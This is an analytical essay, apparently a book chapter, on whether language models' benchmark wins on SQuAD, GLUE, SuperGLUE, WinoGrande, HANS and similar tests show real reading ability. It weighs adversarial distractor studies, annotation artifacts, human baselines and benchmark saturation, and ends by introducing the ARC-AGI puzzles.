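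Every answer is a *span*, an unbroken run of words from the paragraph. Spans were appealing in large part because they are easier to mark than free answers, but they rule out questions whose answers the reader has to put together in her own words. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 questions by hand and found that about 14% required combining information from more than one sentence.

They scored answers in two ways. *Exact match* is the percentage of answers identical to one that a crowdworker gave, ignoring punctuation and articles such as "the". F1 gives partial credit:

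F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the share of words in the system's answer that also appear in the crowdworker's answer, and *R* is the share of words in the crowdworker's answer that also appear in the system's. Suppose the system answers "monsoon trough" and the worker highlighted "movement of the monsoon trough", which counts as four words because the scoring ignores "the". Then *P* is 1, *R* is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, but the exact-match score is zero.

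For the human baseline, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to each test question and marked one of them against the others. People scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1, and these figures rose to 82.3 and 91.2 in a revised version of the data. Most of the human "errors" were like the monsoon example, where two people agreed on the answer but highlighted different amounts of text. The baseline also depended on how it was measured. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test, gives a human F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD, whereas Rajpurkar and colleagues had measured 90.5 on SQuAD's development set.

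### The announcements of January 2018

According to Beijing Review's *Reading Between the Lines*, an Alibaba system scored 82.44 on exact match in a Stanford reading test on January 5, 2018, against 82.304 for people. Microsoft's score of 82.65 became final a day later. In *Microsoft, Alibaba AI programs beat humans in a Stanford reading test*, Lee (2018) wrote, "The robots are coming." Other headlines included Bloomberg's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) and SiliconANGLE's *Thanks to Alibaba and Microsoft, AI can now beat humans at reading* (2018).

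SQuAD's test set has 9,533 questions, so Alibaba's system outscored people by about 13 questions. Bloomberg reported that the system had answered more than 100,000 questions, but almost 88,000 of those were for training.

Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) concluded that they weren't. It quoted one of SQuAD's creators as saying that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder". The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg told the fact-checkers that the human score was meant to check the quality of the data, not to measure how well people read. The workers whose answers produced that score had been encouraged to spend about 24 seconds on each one and earned about six cents for it. When a question asked for the home of the Scottish Parliament, one person answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building", which lowered the human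 score although nobody had misread anything.

A system can learn from 88,000 training examples how much text crowdworkers usually highlight, so a narrow lead on exact match may be weak evidence of reading ability. Still, the 2016 SQuAD paper's own program scored only 40.4 on exact match. Systems had become much better at finding answers in a paragraph, but it was unclear how they did it.

### Sentences added to mislead

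Jia and Liang had already examined this six months before the announcements. Liang was one of SQuAD's creators. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. They built these sentences in four steps:

1. Change some words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about an NBC division and foreign television.
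2. Choose a fake answer of the right type, such as "Central Park".
3. Turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer, John Elway, was clear from the paragraph. After Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean who wore jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a system that had answered correctly changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

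Jia and Liang tried up to five sentences on each system and kept the one that lowered its score most. The average F1 of sixteen systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. This method also lowered people's score, from 92.6 to 79.5. The fairer comparison uses one approved sentence picked at random. People then lost 3.4 points, and the systems lost about 29 on average.

In the four systems studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence. These systems evidently looked for text that resembled the question, without reliably checking whether it was about the same people and events. A system could therefore get a high SQuAD score without making that check.

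Jia and Liang also retrained one system on paragraphs with such sentences added. Its F1 on the altered test rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it scored only 39.2 when they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. This result supports the view that the tests measured something narrower.

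The experiment doesn't show that every system that could score high on SQuAD had this weakness. Jia and Liang didn't test the Alibaba or Microsoft system, and Bowman showed that the same added sentences lowered later systems' scores much less.

### Taking away the question or the passage

A system could also take a cruder shortcut and answer without reading both the question and the passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested for this by training systems on data with either the questions or the passages scrambled. A system that still did well couldn't have been combining the two.

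On some tests, systems did well even when part of the input was withheld. The Children's Book Test gives twenty sentences of a story and asks for the word missing from the next sentence. When that word was a verb, one system scored 55.7% when given only the incomplete sentence and 52.5% when also given the story. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of simple computer-written stories, a system that never saw the real question got more than half the answers right.

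SQuAD held up well when checked for whether a system needed both the question and the passage. One system's F1 fell from 79.1 on the intact test to 14.8 without the right question and 4.0 without the right passage. The 4.0 is partly a product of the format, because an answer has to be a span of text from the passage and the scrambled passages were mostly random words. But the drop to 14.8 is good evidence that the system used the question.

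So Kaushik and Lipton found little in SQuAD of the fault they were looking for. But their method can't detect a shortcut that uses both the question and the passage, and Jia and Liang had found one of those, which was to match the question to the most similar sentence in the passage.

### Questions with no answer

The matching strategy worked on SQuAD partly because the paragraph always contained the answer, so a system could pick the most promising span without deciding whether it was good enough. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, June 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, each written so that something in the text looks like an answer. One question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty. The paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty protecting whales without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A system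 gets full credit for the question if it declines to answer.

The best system tested had an F1 score of 85.8 on the old version, only 5.4 points below people. After training on the new version, which included unanswerable questions, it scored 66.3 there, while people scored 89.5. Declining every question would have scored 48.9. Since the system had been trained on unanswerable questions, unfamiliarity can't explain its low score. Roughly half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions, from both people and machines, were decoys planted by the question writers.

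Rajpurkar and colleagues also changed the human baseline to a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question. They acknowledged that scoring one person's answers had probably made the old baseline too low.

Systems passed the new version too. By 2023 the human baseline had fallen to 30th place on its public ranking, 4.1 points behind the best system on exact match. The systems can't have succeeded by always picking the likeliest span, because they would have got every unanswerable question wrong, and those are about half the test. They could still have relied on subtler cues, since people wrote the new questions specifically to be unanswerable, and people who write to order tend to repeat themselves.

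### Inference without the premise

Researchers found this problem in tests of inference. In *natural language inference*, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must classify the hypothesis as following from the premise (*entailment*), conflicting with it (*contradiction*) or doing neither (*neutral*). The main collections of these pairs were SNLI and the more varied MultiNLI. For both, crowdworkers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

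In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that was given only the hypothesis, without the premise. Judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise requires reading both, so the classifier should have done no better than always giving the most common answer, which is right about 35% of the time. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI.

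The crowdworkers who wrote the test sentences had left clues to the answers. They often wrote contradictions by adding a word like "not" or "nobody", or by describing someone as sleeping. They wrote sentences that followed from the original by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, which neither followed from the original nor contradicted it, they often added a purpose. Given a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was selling them "to help provide for her family". Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, whose example used the general words "animals" and "outdoors" and included a purpose, with a puppy running to catch a stick.

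This shows that a score of 67% on SNLI is no evidence of inference. To see whether the leading models relied on the same clues, Gururangan and colleagues tested three of them separately on the items the simple classifier had got wrong, which they called "hard", and the items it had got right, which they called "easy". The best model scored 72.7% on the hard SNLI items and 93.4% on the easy ones.

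They conclude that most of the models' success came from the easy items. That is true, but mostly because easy items made up 67% of the test. These items supplied about 72% of the best model's right answers. A model that used only the classifier's clues would have got nearly all the hard items wrong, so the best model was also using the premise. The clues raised its score, perhaps by a lot, but couldn't account for all of it.

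### Three rules about overlapping words

A model can use the premise without understanding it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models had learned to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. In MultiNLI's training data, this rule gave the right answer for 2,158 examples and the wrong one for only 261. To test their suspicion, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs based on this rule and two narrower versions of it. The rule gives the right answer for only half of these pairs.

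BERT had scored 84% on MultiNLI. The table shows its scores on HANS, where guessing would get 50%.

| Rule: the hypothesis follows if it is... | Example where the rule fails | BERT where the rule works | BERT where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
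| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

Scores this far below chance mean that BERT was consistently giving the answer the rules predict rather than guessing. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", it was wrong every time. Three other models did about as badly or worse.

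Some of the sentences are hard for people as well. Even after McCoy and colleagues excluded just over half of the crowdworkers for failing simple checks, the rest averaged 76%, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well when the rules gave the right answer (75%) and when they didn't (77%), so they weren't following the rules.

McCoy and colleagues thought BERT failed mostly because of its training data, since other work had shown that it could distinguish subjects from objects. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, about 8% of the original amount, BERT got almost everything on HANS right. That would fit the view that BERT already had the ability and only needed to learn what the task was.

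They then left some sentence types out of the extra training, and the results were mixed. BERT's score on one omitted type, a misleading sentence with a relative clause, rose from 1% to 93%, so it had partly learned to use sentence structure. But it went from always accepting that "The tourists supported the authors" follows from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to never accepting it. The extra training still included passive sentences paired with hypotheses that didn't follow from them, and BERT may have learned to reject every inference from a passive sentence.

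The HANS results therefore show that BERT's 84% did not mean it had mastered the basic logic of English sentences. They are weaker evidence about what the underlying model could have learned from better examples.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

These tests also became parts of larger ones. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined existing language tasks into one benchmark, *GLUE*, because they wanted models that could handle more than one kind of task. Its nine tasks include judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. One task is MultiNLI, another reuses SQuAD's questions, and a third reuses the Winograd sentences, so GLUE inherited some of those tests' faults. A system's score is its average over the nine tasks.

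The human baseline for GLUE came later. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 examples of each task, and the crowdworkers averaged 87.1. The best system score rose from 70.0 at GLUE's launch to 83.9 on May 24, 2019. By early July, a little over a year after the launch and only weeks after the human baseline was set, another system had passed that baseline with a score of 88.4.

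The average GLUE score hid weaknesses on individual tasks. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) note that systems were ahead of people on only four of GLUE's nine tasks. GLUE also came with a set of inference problems that experts had written to test specific points of grammar, logic and knowledge. Systems scored 0.42 on these and people scored 0.80, where 1 is a perfect score.

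SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, keeping its two hardest tasks and adding others chosen from about 30 proposals. The eight tasks include answering yes/no questions that people had typed into Google, choosing the more likely cause of an event, and deciding whether "board" means the same in "room and board" and "nailed boards across the windows". People averaged 89.8 and the best BERT-based system 71.5. The gap arose partly because the selection had deliberately excluded proposed tasks that were too easy for a system based on BERT.

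Wang and colleagues expected that large gains on SuperGLUE would require "substantive innovations in a number of core areas of machine learning". By 2023, people ranked eighth on SuperGLUE and 23rd on GLUE. The systems above them were language models trained first on general text, as BERT had been, though some were hundreds of times larger. The 2019 gap between BERT and people therefore did not reflect a limit on how well this approach could score on SuperGLUE.

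It is hard to accuse these critics of moving the goalposts out of hostility to the machines. Samuel Bowman helped to make SNLI, MultiNLI, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and was also one of Gururangan's co-authors. Jia and Liang published their objection before any system passed SQuAD, and both the hypothesis-only experiment and HANS appeared before any system passed GLUE. SQuAD 2.0 came after the pass it responded to, but it tested the same ability and was published with a human score for the next system to beat.

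### How good were the human baselines?

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the human scores used in these comparisons. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people had answered only a small sample of the questions given to the systems. Recorded pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. The table lists four of the tasks, with the best score among the top five systems for each.

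| Task | People | Best system | How the human score arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 89.0 | 92.4 | 100 of more than 3,000 questions |
| Questions on several sentences (MultiRC) | 81.8 | 89.6 | Four people, pay unknown |
| Missing names in news stories (ReCoRD) | 91.7 | 96.4 | Crowdworkers at $3.60 an hour |
| Word meanings (WiC) | 80.0 | 77.7 | Average of four people's separate scores |

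The system's 3.4-point lead over people on BoolQ may be due only to chance, because the human score comes from a sample of just 100 questions. If people would get 89% of all the BoolQ questions right, their score on a random 100 could easily be six points higher or lower.

Some of the official answers are also wrong. According to one BoolQ passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is yes, so a careful reader who answers no is marked wrong. Declerck and colleagues argue that a system can still give the official answer to such questions by picking up patterns shared by the training and test data, which people have no way of knowing.

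Some of these flaws favor the humans. On several tasks, the human score is a majority vote of five people, which usually scores higher than one of them would alone. The systems' lead on the original SQuAD had grown to 8.3 points by 2023, which is far too large for a few unlucky questions to explain, though disputes over how much text to highlight may explain part of it.

The systems that outscored people were also specialists, fine-tuned on each task. Declerck and colleagues cite early tests of ChatGPT, which had no such training. It scored 58.0 on the cause-and-effect task, where guessing gets 50 and the leading systems got between 97 and 99. The way testers posed the questions may partly explain the low score. But few people who had used both ChatGPT and the leading systems would have called ChatGPT the worse reader, so a high SuperGLUE score seems to have depended heavily on practice with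 SuperGLUE's own tasks.

Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman language understanding. They add that nobody could claim the opposite either, because nobody had yet compared people and systems under fair conditions.

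## Whether the ability carried over to altered and harder tests

Altered tests give the clearest evidence of whether models gained the ability or the original tests measured something narrower, because only a real ability, rather than a shortcut, should hold up when the test changes.

### WinoGrande

In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to build a large Winograd-style test without shortcuts. They paid crowdworkers 40 cents for each pair of twin sentences. To keep the workers from repeating themselves, the researchers had them build each pair around a word from a randomly assigned article on WikiHow, a website of practical instructions. Three other workers then checked every question. A question passed if most of them chose the intended answer, they found it unambiguous, and it couldn't be answered by word association alone. About 53,000 of the 77,000 questions passed.

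Sakaguchi and colleagues then ran an automatic filter, AfLite, to remove shortcuts that people might miss:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, and discard those.
2. Use this model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers.
3. Train 64 very simple classifiers on the numbers, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions, and have them answer the others.
4. Remove up to 500 of the questions that at least three-quarters of the classifiers got right. Repeat until fewer than 500 qualify.

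The filter left 12,282 questions. In one pair that it removed, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting in one question and dull in the other, and the task was to decide whether "them" meant the balls or the blocks. A program could answer by matching two pleasant words, "loved" and "exciting". Sakaguchi and colleagues count that as a shortcut, but knowing that animals like to play with exciting things is arguably common sense. The filter removes questions that were easy for RoBERTa, which can include questions that test simple knowledge as well as those with shortcuts.

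People scored 94.0% on the finished test. The best models scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how many training sentences they had. Some of that gap came from how the questions were selected, since Sakaguchi and colleagues had kept those that most people got right and removed those that a leading model answered easily. Bowman's warning about tests built from a model's own failures applies here too, though less strongly.

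Most of the gap then closed. A fine-tuned system reached 91.2% by 2021. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 later scored 87.5%. This lower score is better evidence of common sense, because GPT-4 was given only a few worked examples instead of up to 41,000 training sentences.

Kocijan and colleagues say that the 91.2% came "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". Unless they have independent evidence that the system lacked common sense, they are assuming what the test was meant to establish. Their objection to the questions is stronger, because the filter often removed one twin and kept the other, leaving many sentences that aren't Winograd schemas. Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share without a twin at about a third, while Kocijan and colleagues put it at slightly more than half. Paired scoring is impossible for these sentences. Gevers and colleagues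 also found 82 faulty items among the 1,267 they checked, some ungrammatical and some solvable by word association.

### The same sentences in other words

Gevers and colleagues then reworded WinoGrande questions so that the missing word came last. The trophy sentence, for instance, might end "and the thing that is too large is the trophy". Language models drafted the new versions, and the researchers picked the best draft for each question and corrected 433 of them by hand. They did the same for 100 of the original Winograd sentences. They tested only *base models*, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Guessing would score about 50%.

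| Model | WinoGrande | Reworded | Winograd sample | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% | 82% | 58% |
| Llama 1 65B | 77% | 67% | 91% | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% | 88% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% | 86% | 58% |

Gevers and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande overestimates the reasoning of language models. But they changed the scoring along with the sentences. On the originals, they compared only the probabilities of the words after each candidate noun, which leaves out a model's general preference for one noun. On the reworded versions nothing follows the candidate, so they compared the probabilities of the candidates themselves, and that preference can change the answer. They think the new scoring is fairer and suggest that the change could explain the drop in scores on the reworded versions. Another sign that the results depend heavily on method is that the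 largest Gemma 2 model scored only 66% on the original WinoGrande questions, worse than the smaller one in the table, although its developers had reported 83.7%.

The change of scoring is a weaker explanation for why the Winograd scores fell much further than the WinoGrande scores. Llama 2 lost 22 points on the Winograd sentences and 8 on WinoGrande. The Winograd collection had been online for years, and one large body of training text contains 58.2% of it. The same text contains only 1.7% of the WinoGrande questions that Gevers and colleagues used, and Llama 1, which was trained on it, did not do significantly better on those. So the models had probably memorized some of the Winograd sentences, and something else lowered their WinoGrande scores. But with only 100 Winograd sentences, any single Winograd score could easily be off by eight or nine points.

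These models' results show that a score near 90% on the published Winograd sentences was poor evidence of how a base model would do on rewritten ones. Because the models date from 2022 to 2024, the results are weak evidence of how the best models of 2026 would do.

### Small changes that reverse the answer

Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning is only half a check, because a model that ignored the meaning could also give steady answers. *Contrast sets* supply the other half. An expert takes a test item and makes small edits to it, usually enough to change the correct answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set *C*(*x*) as a sample of items *x*′ that lie within a small distance of the original item *x*, each with its own correct answer *y*′. A model is *consistent* on the set if

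*ŷ*(*x*′) = *y*′ for every *x*′ in *C*(*x*)

where *ŷ*(*x*′) is the model's answer. Paired scoring of Winograd twins is the same rule for a set of two.

The rule is so strict that a model that gets 90% of single items right, with errors falling at random, would be consistent on only 66% of sets of four. A low consistency score is therefore a sign of a shortcut only if it is lower than random errors would produce, or if the errors follow a pattern, as RoBERTa's did when it chose the same noun for both twins.

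Testers can also spoil a contrast set by how they use it. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a collection of tests for judging models against the European Union's AI Act, includes a contrast set for BoolQ, the yes/no questions from SuperGLUE. The model receives a passage, the original question, its correct answer, and a modified question whose answer is the opposite. Going by that description, a program could answer every modified question correctly by reversing the answer it was given, without reading the passage.

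### Later models on HANS and on distractors

HANS is a set of sentence pairs built to expose the word-overlap rule, and BERT had scored no more than 16% on the pairs where the rule failed. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HANS, with a few worked examples from MultiNLI in the prompt, and reports six scores for each model on each kind of pair. GPT-4 scored 94% to 100% where the answer was "entailment", as the rule predicts. Where it wasn't, GPT-4's scores ranged from 35% to 94%, with an average of about 61% and four of the six below 50%. This is a big improvement on BERT, but GPT-4 was probably still relying on the rule, since it did much worse when the rule failed.

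Later results suggest that much of the trouble came from how testers presented the task. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) gave HANS and four other inference tests to six base models, the largest being Llama 3.1 405B. Without worked examples, the models did poorly on every test but one. A single example raised their scores a lot, and the gains leveled off at around ten examples. BERT had needed 30,000 extra examples to do well on HANS. Nobody can learn English grammar from one example, so the larger models must already have had most of the ability they needed. But the examples came from the same tests, so they may have shown a model which trap to avoid as well as what the task was. Contamination is unlikely to explain the HANS results, because Madaan and colleagues found almost no contamination from HANS in the models' training text.

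Forty of the answers that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong on MultiNLI were also examined, and all 40 involved some ambiguity. In one case, 31 of 100 people had given the same "wrong" answer as the model. When the remaining errors are mostly on questions where people disagree, researchers can learn little more from the test about what the model lacks. Every model still scored 70% or below on Adversarial NLI, a harder test that people wrote to defeat the best models of the day.

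For reading comprehension, *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) has the closest match to Jia and Liang's misleading sentences. The paper used questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and added fake paragraphs that lead plausibly to another answer. GPT-4's F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two fake paragraphs, and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. In 2017, one added sentence had lowered systems' scores by about 29 points on average. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, and the GPT-4 figures rest on 250 questions, but GPT-4 seems to have been much harder to mislead than the systems of 2017, though it could still be misled.

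### Does rewording stop mattering once a model is good enough?

If sensitivity to wording is a sign that a model lacks an ability, the sensitivity should fade as the model masters the task. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, report that it does. They took 100 questions from each of six tests and gave nine open models 24 versions of each question. Some versions paraphrased the question, while others added a random string of characters or changed the worked examples. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions.

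Accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the differences in robustness. On a set of film reviews, models judged the sentiment correctly 95% to 97% of the time and were robust on 81% to 94% of the reviews. If their errors had fallen at random across the versions, they would have been robust on only 33% to 54%. Models with similar accuracy could still differ, however. On BoolQ, two versions of the same open model were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

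This supports the view that fragile performance is often just incomplete mastery, but it covers only light changes. A random string at the end of the prompt would not disturb a model that judged entailment by word overlap, so a model could pass this kind of test and still be using that shortcut. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) also found larger effects. Random alterations to prompts cut the accuracy of GPT-5-nano by about 7%, of Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 22% and of a small Gemma model by about 36%. Most of the models in that study were small, and none was the strongest available at the time.

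GSM-Symbolic, from 2024, altered arithmetic tests in a similar way. It rewrites grade-school word problems with new names and numbers so that a model can't rely on having seen the originals.

### Tasks with no familiar answer

One of the invented-language experiments by Zimmerman and colleagues has a particularly good control. They listed pairs of letters that rarely occur together in English and included the list in two prompts. In one, they told the model to ignore the list and write an ordinary English story, and in the other, they told it to write a story in a new language built from those pairs. In a third prompt, they only asked for a story.

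Rare pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical story when the prompt told it to use them, and 0.2% when the prompt told it to ignore them. Two other models showed the same contrast. Both of these prompts included the list of rare pairs, so models that only repeated text from the prompt should have produced about equally many under either instruction. Llama, the base model in the study, barely used the rare pairs in either case.

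Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large bodies of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts, so memorization is a very unlikely explanation. They see this as evidence that models can work from the meaning of an instruction, but they don't think ordinary benchmarks could have shown it. Familiar patterns usually lead to the same answer as the meaning does, so a right answer doesn't show which one a model used. Their own tasks set the two against each other, as the Winograd sentences were also supposed to do.

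### How tests wear out

Repaired tests have mostly gone the way of the originals, with the best models bunching together near the top. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied this *saturation* in 60 text benchmarks. By their definition, a test is saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test allows. They measure it from the scores of the five best models. Let *s*₁ be the best score, *s*₅ the fifth best and *n* the number of questions. The index is

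*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

*R* compares the gap between the models with the expected error in that gap. A small gap gives an *S* near 1. Akhtar and colleagues call a test highly saturated when *S* is at least 0.7. Of the 60 tests, 29 were highly saturated, and 14 of those had an *S* above 0.9.

That share depends a good deal on how the index calculates error. It divides by the square root of *n*, the number of questions, instead of the usual *n*, to keep a few very large tests from dominating the results. For a test with 10,000 questions and scores of 95% and 93%, the index is 0.70, which counts as high saturation. With the usual formula, the gap would be about six times its expected error and the index would be practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula and found that only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in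 the same one of their five categories, though the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. Their ranking of tests is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated. The index also leaves out the part of the definition about high scores, so a test on which every leading model does equally badly could get a high value.

Saturation rose with age, from 43% of benchmarks less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old, but this modest trend could be due to chance. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference. If leaked answers were the main cause of saturation, private tests should have saturated more slowly, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence against that explanation. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and ARC-AGI was among those that lasted. Crowdsourced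 tests are older on average, which makes it hard to say how much of the difference is due to expert authorship. Still, the result fits what happened with SNLI and MultiNLI, where the habits of hired writers gave away many of the answers.

A saturated test can't usefully rank the best models, but Akhtar and colleagues point out that if the test was valid, saturation means that models have mastered the task. The index can't show whether the test was valid.

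### Easy questions, asked more than once

Most new tests are made harder so that models will not pass them easily. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) instead collected questions that most people find easy. They started from failures that users had posted on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants.

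The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then required a model to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across the variants in a family. On this measure the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models had an 80-point gap between what it could sometimes get right and what it got right every time.

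The leading models' original 3% error rate is enough to explain their fall to 86%. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time and sixteen in a row about 61% of the time. Kelly and colleagues are right that the drop matters to anyone who wants to rely on a model, but it doesn't reveal a weakness beyond the errors already counted in the single-try score.

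Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and giving a model more time to reason helped much less on visual questions than on text. Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had failed at least once in four tries, so the scores exaggerate how often models fail at easy things in general. The test provides little evidence about common sense, since only 16 of its 544 questions come under "commonsense and physical reasoning".

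SimpleBench is closer to the old commonsense tests. It has more than 200 multiple-choice text questions about space and time, social situations and trick wordings. It was introduced as a test on which ordinary people outperform the best models. That claim has since been crossed out on its website, along with the 81.9% score of Claude Fable, the top model at the time. The human baseline of 83.7% comes from only nine people, so it could be several points too high or too low. But the large advantage that people once had on this kind of question has gone.

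### Can an ability be present but unreliable?

A tennis player who misses a third of her first serves can still serve, though unreliably. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires reliable success under some set of conditions but doesn't fix a rate, and the reasonable rate surely differs from task to task. It should also depend on how easy the task is to get right by luck. Someone guessing between two answers has a 94% chance of being right at least once in four tries, so an occasional success on a Winograd sentence is no evidence of ability. Listing the colors of five letters in the right order is much harder to do by guessing, so even an occasional success is quite good evidence.

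The pattern of failures is more informative than their number. If a model gets a question right on most tries, its errors are probably slips, and taking the most common of several answers would fix most of them. If it always fails the same variant of a question, repetition won't help, and it probably lacks an ability it needs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models could solve every family of questions when they had four tries. On text, more reasoning removed many of the remaining errors, as we would expect if the models had the ability but failed to use it. More reasoning helped much less with the visual errors, so those look more like a missing ability.

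Common sense may be a special case, since part of having it is not making absurd mistakes. A person who tried to fit a suitcase inside a trophy one time in thirty would seem to lack common sense. By this standard, a model that knows nearly everything common sense requires can still lack some of it if it occasionally makes such mistakes. This is a weaker criticism than the one critics made in 2019, when the question was whether models had any of the relevant knowledge.

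### Evidence from outside the tests

Reliability matters much less where someone can check each result and discard the failures, and mathematics is the clearest case. The recent achievements of language models that Kelly and colleagues mention include AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow, and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. The Navier–Stokes work is formally verified, meaning a computer has checked every step, and the formalization is written in Lean, a language made for such checking.

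Most objections to tests don't apply to these results. The answer to an open problem can't be in the training data, and a proof checker rejects an argument that only resembles a correct one. Progress on these problems was also the goal itself, so it didn't have to be a fair substitute for something else. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, and the term "AI-assisted" doesn't specify how much of the thinking people did.

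Computer-checked proofs are most relevant to one of the four gaps Russell listed, the management of thinking. Russell described AlphaGo as doing millions of computations all of one kind, and a long proof can't be produced that way. Someone or something has to choose intermediate goals and abandon approaches that aren't working. The proofs are also somewhat relevant to the cumulative learning of concepts and theories, because they build on the work of earlier mathematicians. But Russell wanted a system that forms new concepts, keeps them and uses them to learn more, and a single proof doesn't show this.

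They have almost no bearing on discovering actions in the physical world, such as Russell's robot finding out that standing up is useful. They also have little bearing on common sense, because a formal proof states all its assumptions, whereas the trophy sentence is hard for machines because it leaves them out.

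## The ARC-AGI puzzles, a test series revised after each success

SuperGLUE and the Winograd schemas measured how well a system could do tasks it might have practiced. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought such scores could never show intelligence. He argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data.

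Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and reach the same level of skill over the same range of tasks, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent.

This gave Chollet a reply to people who complain about the AI effect. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability she could have used to learn many other things. A chess program's skill may instead come from its programmers. Chollet thought the complaint confused the process of intelligence, which took place in the programmers, with the program they produced. In his view, skill at a task shows intelligence only if the task itself consists of learning many new things.

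*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning covers everything people mean by the word, though it grants that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. But Chollet stated his definition before any machine did well on his test, so critics can hold him to it.

### How the puzzles work

Chollet called his test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, and its first version is now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids, with an input and an output in each pair. The solver works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new input, choosing the size of the output grid and the color of every cell. One puzzle requires extending a diagonal line that rebounds when it touches a red obstacle, a rule the solver has to infer from the examples because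 no text explains it. Only an exactly correct grid counts, and the original rules allowed three tries.

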